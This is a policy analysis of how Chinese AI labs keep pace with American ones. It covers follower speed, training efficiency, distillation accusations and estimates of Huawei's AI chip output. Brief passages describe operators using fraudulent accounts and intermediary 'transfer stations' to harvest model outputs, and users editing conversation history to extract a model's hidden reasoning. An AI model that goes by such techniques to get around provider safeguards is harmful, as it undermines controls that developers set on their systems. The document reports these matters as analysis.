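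These rates depend on the follower learning what the leader knows. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, companies publish papers, and competitors can work out where to look just from hearing that something works. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that, within seven months, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less training compute.

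Copying still takes time and chips. Even if a Chinese lab understood a new American model the day it came out, its own training run might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy the results. And American labs can learn from Chinese ones, whose papers and models are easier to study.

### If most Claude models took less computing power than people thought

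*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that methods matter more than the size of the training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

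*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning. But the claim covers only "most" models, and in a reply there Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, suggests that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more computing power. The claim also may not hold for other American companies. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

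A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 30 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but about 33,000 H100s could finish it in three months at 40% of their maximum speed. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI cards to China in 2025, though many of them were much weaker than an H100. If a frontier model needs no more than 10²⁶ operations, export controls cannot stop a determined Chinese company from carrying out the final training run.

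The shortage of computing power matters more before the training run, when researchers are looking for the methods that make it so cheap. The article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes how American companies spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long run. It also mentions the suspicion that xAI's Grok 4, despite its huge amount of training data, was not much better than its smaller rivals because it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

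Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how labs make this kind of progress:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same researchers and a tenth of the research compute, a lab would progress 2.8 times more slowly (10^0.45). To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much labour (10^(0.45/0.55)). The exponents are rough guesses, but in any formula of this type, algorithmic progress depends on chips as well as ideas. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

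That formula describes labs that make their own discoveries. A Chinese lab can skip much of that work if American discoveries reach it, so what Kaplan's statement means for China depends on how well American companies keep their secrets. If the methods spread within months, a Chinese lab needs only enough chips for a modest training run and the experiments to get it working. If they don't, a lab with a tenth of the chips will find new methods more slowly and fall further behind.

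Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), also show gains after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A lab without the computing power for a bigger pre-training run may therefore still improve its model a great deal with reinforcement learning. This fits thezvi's impression that Kimi K3 was further behind in pre-training than in post-training.

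### Distillation

In its original sense, distillation trains a *student* model to imitate the probabilities that a *teacher* model gives to every possible next token:

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

The student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to possible next words, as well as from the word it chooses. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 30%, the student learns that both are reasonable. Outsiders generally get only text from the leading American models, so they train their own models on it as they would on any other text. Nearly everyone calls this distillation, though Epoch AI considers the term inaccurate.

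Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because one expensive query's answer can be used repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The practice is legal and common in other countries, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

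#### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, lists how many exchanges with Claude Anthropic attributes to each developer: more than 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the operators used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody has independently verified the counts, and they cover different periods.

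In September 2026, three US security agencies went further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses those four developers, as well as Zhipu and StepFun, of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The companies allegedly hid the origin of their requests to American models by sending them through intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

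The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation plays a central role. But the number of requests does not show how much the resulting models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

Some of the advisory's details also don't fit the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5's outputs only for later versions, and the advisory's dates would still be wrong.

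DeepSeek has denied the main accusation about R1, that it learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Its researchers told the reviewers this when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, although they said the web pages used to train R1's base model would have included some AI-generated text. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about distillation. In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

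A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic cited distillation in arguing for tighter export controls the same week that Moonshot announced K3.

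#### How much it could explain

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek's own use of the technique. It trained several Qwen models on R1's outputs, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
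| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students did well on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, even when they were tiny, but their scores on the harder tests fell much more as they got smaller. Based on a wider range of evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a broad set of skills with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The MATH results alone would suggest that distillation can replace almost all of the computing power behind a model.

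Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, less than 0.03% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, its 150,000 exchanges would have yielded only 1.2 billion tokens. That seems too little to explain DeepSeek's models, unless the company also used accounts that Anthropic missed or relied mainly on other American companies' models.

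Even if the accusation about Fable 5 is true, it can't explain how Moonshot built a model as large as K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is enough time to collect data and use it in the last stages of post-training, but hardly enough to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Fable 5 may still have made K3 better at particular tasks, such as coding.

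Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning. A model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason reliably in many different situations, so a Chinese lab still needs practice tasks, graders and the chips to run them.

#### Why distilled models might have gaps

The Decoder suggests that K3 had poor hacking results in July 2026 because a model trained on another model's outputs can't learn from answers the other model refuses to give. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so Claude's outputs would contain plenty of good programming but very little hacking. The official tests were run with some of those safeguards off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

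The theory is plausible for K3, but the pattern could have other causes. K3 was also far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and American companies don't need to block mathematics. Hacking and difficult mathematics may take more reinforcement learning than Moonshot had done by July.

Later results make the second explanation more likely. By their developers' own measurements, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro were far better at hacking than their predecessors from two or three months earlier, even though Moonshot had removed attack material from K3.1 Pro's training. If Chinese labs had depended on American outputs for this skill, the filters should have held them back for longer.

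#### The American response in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that one of them, "preserved thinking", stops users from editing a conversation's history, which is a way of getting a model to reveal its reasoning. The three security agencies had recommended that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information with each other, and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

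By mid-October, the US government had not put any of the developers on the Entity List over distillation. A listing would require American suppliers to get a licence to sell to them. The government acted on chips instead, with a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

Zhipu may have been the first lab affected by the new safeguards. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who said better protection against distillation was part of the reason. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match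 models three or four times as large.

### Talent and tuning

Chinese labs are unlikely to be making up for having less computing power by paying more for researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI finds that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions also stay there.

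Chinese labs may not need the best hardware, however. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the success of open-weight developers on established benchmarks to abundant talent and sufficient computing power. A lab needs enough computing power to run the necessary experiments, but beyond that minimum, good engineers can copy a known result, and ten times as many chips may gain the lab only a few months.

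The same article says that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores than closed American ones do, because they need to show investors and users that they are keeping up. This must account for some of the apparent closeness, since open-weight models are further behind on private tests than on public ones. But even the lag of eight to ten months on private tests is short for labs with a tenth of the money, so tuning for benchmarks can't fully explain how close they are.

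### Weighing the explanations

Chinese labs don't need to be better at research than American ones to come close with less computing power. Following seven months behind cuts the computing power needed for a model two- or threefold, and distillation may cut it several-fold again. Multiplied together, these savings could come close to the factor of ten. But they overlap, because learning from a model's outputs is one way to find out what its developer knows, so the total saving is probably smaller.

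Efficient design may therefore explain part of the narrow gap, and it also affects the other explanations. Even a lab that relies on distillation needs engineers who can train 2.8 trillion parameters on limited hardware to build a model like K3. The public evidence doesn't fully support either Washington's view that distillation is the main reason for the narrow gap or the opposite view that ingenuity has freed Chinese labs from needing chips.

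Benchmark scores alone cannot settle the matter, as SCSP points out, because progress looks the same on a chart wherever it comes from. Other observations would help more:

- If distillation matters most, Chinese labs should slow down soon after American companies block it, even those with plenty of chips. They should also struggle to match models that the public cannot use. GLM-5.3, which came close to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, is a counterexample if its score holds up.
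- If efficient design matters most, other developers should be able to take the published methods, spend the same amount of computing power without any American outputs, and get a similar model.
- If chips matter most, the labs that lose access to rented American hardware should slow down more than those that own their hardware. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely.

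The effects of the American companies' safeguards and the government's new chip rule will be hard to separate, because the companies and the government acted at almost the same time in autumn 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two campaigns as a single squeeze on the methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. The safeguards reportedly delayed GLM-5.5 before the chip rule took effect, and the rule could now push its release into 2027, so either could explain a late or disappointing model.

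## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

Chinese labs that lose access to rented American chips will have to rely more on chips made in China. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, and Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Huawei does not publish a count, so analysts estimate it from the parts:

chips the logic allows = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

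chips the memory allows = usable memory ÷ memory per chip

finished chips = the smaller of the two × packaging yield

Total computing power is the number of finished chips multiplied by the performance of each. Whichever part runs out first limits the number of finished chips, so if memory is scarcer, extra logic dies add no computing power.

### From wafers to logic dies

Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 complete dies of the larger size or 143 of the smaller.

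The yield formula shows how many of them work. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so 0.2 defects per square centimetre is only an illustration:

665 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 6.65) ≈ 26%

400 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 4.00) ≈ 45%

| Per wafer, at 0.2 defects per cm² | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies | 21 | 64 |
| Chips, at two dies each | about 11 | 32 |

Because the 950's dies are smaller, Huawei gets three times as many 950s as 910Cs from a wafer. Each 950 has less computing power (0.51 H100-equivalents compared with about 0.79), but a wafer of them provides about twice as much in total. Huawei could make the 910C's dies large because many of them reportedly came from TSMC, whose factories produce fewer defects than SMIC's, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

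In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations report behind the 4% estimate, McGuire describes the weaker new chip as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make good AI chips in quantity. The yield calculation is consistent with that reading, but it also shows that shrinking the dies was a sensible response and that a weaker chip does not have to mean less computing power overall.

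SMIC probably has enough wafers. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below, which they called a conservative estimate, as 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 32 chips per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 3,900 wafers a month, or 6.5% of the 2026 capacity. Even if only 15% of the dies worked, the chips would take less than 20% of that capacity.

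That capacity also has to cover phone processors and other companies' AI chips. The 950 needs SMIC's newest process, N+3, which may account for only a small part of the capacity, so SMIC could have plenty of advanced wafers in total but too few N+3 wafers.

Huawei is also building its own factories. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, two years after buying almost none. They cited reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. There is little public evidence of that so far, and Epoch's 2026 analysis still treats SMIC as Huawei's manufacturer. If the factories reach that scale, they will add capacity to a part of the supply chain that already seems to have some to spare.

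### Epoch's count for 2026

Epoch AI starts from memory and asks how many chips each source of it could supply:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
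| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The last column divides Epoch's total of 880,000 among the chips. Both versions of the 950 have the same logic dies and perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as an H100. The 910Cs make up the rest of the total.

The 750,000 chips in the first row, half of all the chips in the estimate, are Huawei's reported production target for the 950PR. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but can read only 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's speed. Epoch thinks its memory is similar to the kind used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory speed than decode. It saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second.

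The 910Cs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies bought before the United States restricted its sale. The US government announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. In the meantime, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China, according to Patel and colleagues, bringing the total from all suppliers to about 13 million. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.

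By Epoch's figures, Huawei then made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. That comes to 6.1 million stacks. Epoch also assumes that one package in five fails and takes its memory with it, so Huawei would have used about 7.6 million:

10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks left

2.8 million × 80% ÷ 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs

Smuggled memory supplied part of the 2025 production, so Epoch thinks enough of the stockpile was left for another 150,000 chips. Those would bring the total to 430,000 and use up the stockpile.

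Huawei had a similar reserve of logic dies, having obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC through an intermediary in violation of export controls. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected these to run out within nine months. Because foreign stockpiles explain much of Huawei's output so far, its past production trend is a poor basis for estimating what it can make without them.

The smuggling figure is the least certain in the table. Epoch looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that have allegedly supplied China, attributed their unusually high revenue to smuggling, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative.

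The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high for 2026. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. A broker's report, relayed by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), expected large deliveries of the 950DT only at the end of the year or in early 2027, which it attributed to a lack of capacity, not of demand. If Huawei delivers none of the 240,000 in 2026, its output falls to about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to 720,000 H100s. Its output would then fall from 3.8% to 3.1% of Nvidia's, so even an error this large hardly affects the comparison.

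### The gap with Nvidia

Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. The difference has two parts:

number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 4

computing power per chip: 3.9 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 6.6

Together they amount to a factor of about 26. Even if Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, its chips would provide less than a sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's.

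The best American and Chinese chips differ in computing power by about as much as the average ones do. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950 can perform 2,000 trillion. The gap in memory speed is smaller, with the B300's 8 terabytes a second only twice the speed of the Ascend 950DT. Assuming a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, Epoch AI finds that a buyer gets 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia, but the same memory speed per dollar from either company. The Ascend is therefore a more reasonable purchase for generating answers than for training, provided the customer can get the chips.

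These figures are all based on the chips' rated performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 in practice, compared with the 79% its rating implies.

Counting all Chinese makers gives a somewhat higher total. Huawei shipped only about half of the AI cards that Chinese companies sold at home in 2025, so if it also had 80% of the computing power, the other makers' cards were on average about a quarter as powerful as its own. If its share stays the same, China's total for 2026 will be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5% of Nvidia's. (Nvidia is not the only American supplier either. Google and AMD also design AI chips, and Epoch assumes that Nvidia uses only 52% of the world's HBM this year.)

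Cambricon is one of the more promising chipmakers besides Huawei, and its chips are popular with ByteDance. But its production plans can't simply be added to Huawei's, because both companies depend on SMIC for logic dies and would compete for CXMT's high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects Huawei's share of that memory to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others expand. Until memory is plentiful, a large increase in Cambricon's production would partly displace Huawei's.

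### Why SMIC's transistors are bigger

A *lithography* machine uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer. The most advanced machines use *extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To make details much smaller than that, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

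SMIC has got surprisingly far with this method. Its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be about 20% denser than N+3. TSMC is advancing too, so Epoch thinks TSMC's best process will remain about twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030.

Transistor density explains only part of the performance gap per chip. Nvidia's current chips also have about twice as much logic silicon as the Ascend 950, run at higher power and have better-designed arithmetic circuits. Huawei could work on all three without a new lithography machine, but larger dies would bring back the yield problem it has just avoided.

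In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype 15-watt EUV light source that it says consists of 90% Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the source was still three to five years from mass production. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce roughly 250 watts or more. More power means more wafers an hour, so a 15-watt source could help engineers learn but could not run a profitable factory.

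Besides a light source, a working EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer to within a few nanometres, and it has to run reliably for months. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the announcement may be partly an attempt to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. South Korea's chip industry would suffer if China succeeded, which could bias the experts, but the gap in light-source power supports their doubts. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), China also has a complete EUV prototype, but it had not produced any chips by August.

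Older lithography machines may matter more this decade. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC needs for its advanced chips. James puts the production target at five a year, while ASML makes about 130. SMIC's expansion therefore depends on machines it has already imported or can still buy. China's industry is much stronger in equipment for etching wafers and depositing materials on them, so lithography is the most obvious place where tighter controls would hurt.

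### Why memory runs short first

CXMT has enough wafers to make more HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, almost 15% of the world's production of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is made. But SemiAnalysis estimates that only about 30,000 a month will go to HBM by the end of the year. To switch more wafers to HBM, CXMT needs equipment to make thousands of tiny vertical connections through each die, then thin the dies and stack them accurately.

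Stacking is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so a moderate drop in the quality of each layer can greatly reduce output. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being good, about 66% of stacks will work (0.95⁸). At 85%, only 27% will.

CXMT's actual yield appears to be near the lower figure. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who said as little as 20% of the company's HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, was usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives a range of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT would need about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of memory.

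In late October, CXMT still planned to begin production within two months despite its low yield. This suggests that its customers are desperate, because a company that expected to have plenty of good memory soon would have less reason to start at that yield. But manufacturers usually find and fix defects by running a production line, so CXMT could improve quickly, which would make the 2026 figures a poor guide to 2028.

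Huawei has also designed its own HBM. It plans to present a design that fits twice as many data pins in a given area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins let the memory deliver more data without running each connection faster. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that Huawei and CXMT will both present research at a chip design conference in San Francisco in February 2027.

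Even if the design is good, it is unclear who will manufacture it and how many stacks will work. Downing reports that Huawei already ships its own HBM without naming the source. According to 中财网, the design bonds five whole wafers together. This makes the connections very dense, but the manufacturer can't remove bad dies before bonding, as it could if it stacked dies one at a time.

The best evidence that memory is scarcer than logic is that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling*. This only makes sense if Huawei expects to have logic dies but no memory to put beside them. Similarly, in trade talks in 2025, the Chinese government asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

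### How the estimates differ

| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | 200,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce figure for all Chinese AI chips was almost certainly too low. Patel and colleagues and Epoch both estimate about 800,000 for Huawei alone, which is also consistent with the count of cards sold in China that year. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's data for much of its model.

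McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 has therefore become the usual estimate. This strengthens the report's conclusion, because Huawei stays far behind even in that case. Huawei doubles its output to 4 million chips in 2027, but McGuire expects Nvidia to sell more and much better chips each year, so the combined computing power of Huawei's chips falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

Patel and colleagues did not foresee the 950PR. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for large-scale inference or modern reinforcement learning, so they expected Huawei's output to collapse when its HBM ran out. Without the 950PR, Epoch's estimate for 2026 would be 750,000 chips, consistent with Patel and colleagues' prediction of under a million. They were right about the shortage but underestimated Huawei's ability to design around it. Their forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks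 in 2026 now looks too high.

McGuire and SemiAnalysis disagree about how many logic dies SMIC can make. McGuire suspects that TSMC may have made the dies for nearly all of the 910Bs and 910Cs. SemiAnalysis thought that SMIC could make dies for a million 910Cs in 2025, but that there would not be enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish them. Huawei has asked customers to find their own HBM, which supports SemiAnalysis's view, but 2027 will be a better test because the TSMC dies should be gone by then. If HBM becomes available and Ascend production still doesn't rise, SMIC's yields are worse than SemiAnalysis thinks.

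Both reports argue for keeping or tightening export controls, which gives them a reason to emphasise how much the controls have hurt China. But SemiAnalysis gives unusually high figures for SMIC's capacity, which make the controls on chipmaking machines look less successful.

### Huawei's roadmap

In its earlier roadmap, Huawei promised to double performance from the Ascend 950 to the 960 in late 2027, and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would then be close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, so Epoch AI puts Huawei roughly four years behind. The 950 and 960 share a manufacturing process, and the 970 will probably gain only about 20% in density, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

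In September 2026 Huawei brought its Ascend 960DT chip forward by three quarters. It should now be ready in the first quarter of 2027, and Huawei plans a new generation every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The chip will have 288 gigabytes of memory and read 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times as much as the 950DT, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its 8-bit performance will be 2,000 trillion operations a second, about the same as an H100.

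One well-known forecast is now out of date. McGuire and Epoch both expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. At the time, Huawei's 960 was not due until the end of that year. If the 960DT arrives on time, the gap will be about half as large.

Huawei's total output may not benefit at all, however. The 960DT has twice the arithmetic of the 950DT but also twice the memory, so each gigabyte of HBM supports the same amount of computing power as before. Epoch assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 use a smaller version with 96 gigabytes. The memory for 240,000 of those would be enough for only 80,000 of the 960DT, and the total would fall from about 120,000 H100-equivalents to 80,000. While memory is the bottleneck, a better chip can mean less computing power overall. (It could still be the right choice, because large models need a lot of memory in each chip.)

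#### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei is relying on *LogicFolding*, its name for stacking two or more logic dies. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area even if SMIC can't make them smaller. Signals also travel shorter distances, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

Huawei is trying LogicFolding on phone chips first. It says that partly folding its 2026 Kirin processor raised the density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, cut power by 41% and increased the peak clock speed by 13%. The first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, and Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

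A phone chip is much easier to stack than an AI chip. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies work, so both dies in a stack work 49% of the time. At the same defect density, both would work about 12% of the time if each were as large as the 950's, and less than 2% of the time if each were 800 square millimetres. Huawei could raise these rates by testing the dies first and joining only the good ones, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that join whole wafers. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking makes the heat harder to remove.

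LogicFolding is still a reasonable bet for a company in Huawei's position. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, the memory maker YMTC already joins wafers this way, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that do this. But LogicFolding will not give Huawei a lasting advantage if Nvidia also stacks dies. Nvidia reportedly plans to do so in its Feynman generation in 2028, two years before Huawei does in an Ascend, and with much smaller transistors.

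### What would prove the forecasts wrong

Epoch expects Chinese HBM alone to support about 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, up from about 0.5% in 2026 on the same basis. The 2028 figure can't be compared with Huawei's 4% total for 2026, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which together with the stockpile make up most of that total.

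| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

CXMT is the main thing to watch until then. Epoch's forecast depends on CXMT expanding from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028 and improving its yields. If its yield is still 20% to 30% in 2028, even 1% will probably be too high. If CXMT moves half of its wafers to HBM, as Patel and colleagues think it could, Epoch's figure may be too low by a factor of about two.

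Neither result would bring Huawei close to Nvidia, because by then its weaker chips will limit it almost as much as its shortage of memory. Epoch tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. To prove Epoch's 2028 forecast wrong, Huawei would need both far more memory and chips that deliver much more computing power per gigabyte of it.

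Output in 2030 is harder to predict. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies make 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, about what Nvidia makes in six to nine months of 2026. A Chinese EUV machine in regular production, or LogicFolding with good yields on large dies, would raise output further, but either would have to arrive earlier than most experts expect.

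The forecasts also depend on Nvidia's output, which Epoch expects to quadruple between 2026 and 2028, to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030, that would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. But if a memory shortage or a fall in demand kept Nvidia at its 2026 level, Huawei's output would be 52% to 78% of Nvidia's. China's share in 2030 could therefore be much higher than forecast even if Huawei made no more chips than expected.

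## Adding imported, smuggled and rented chips

Chips made in China account for only about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. The rest comes from chips that they import legally, smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates all four sources, mostly up to the end of 2025:

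| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

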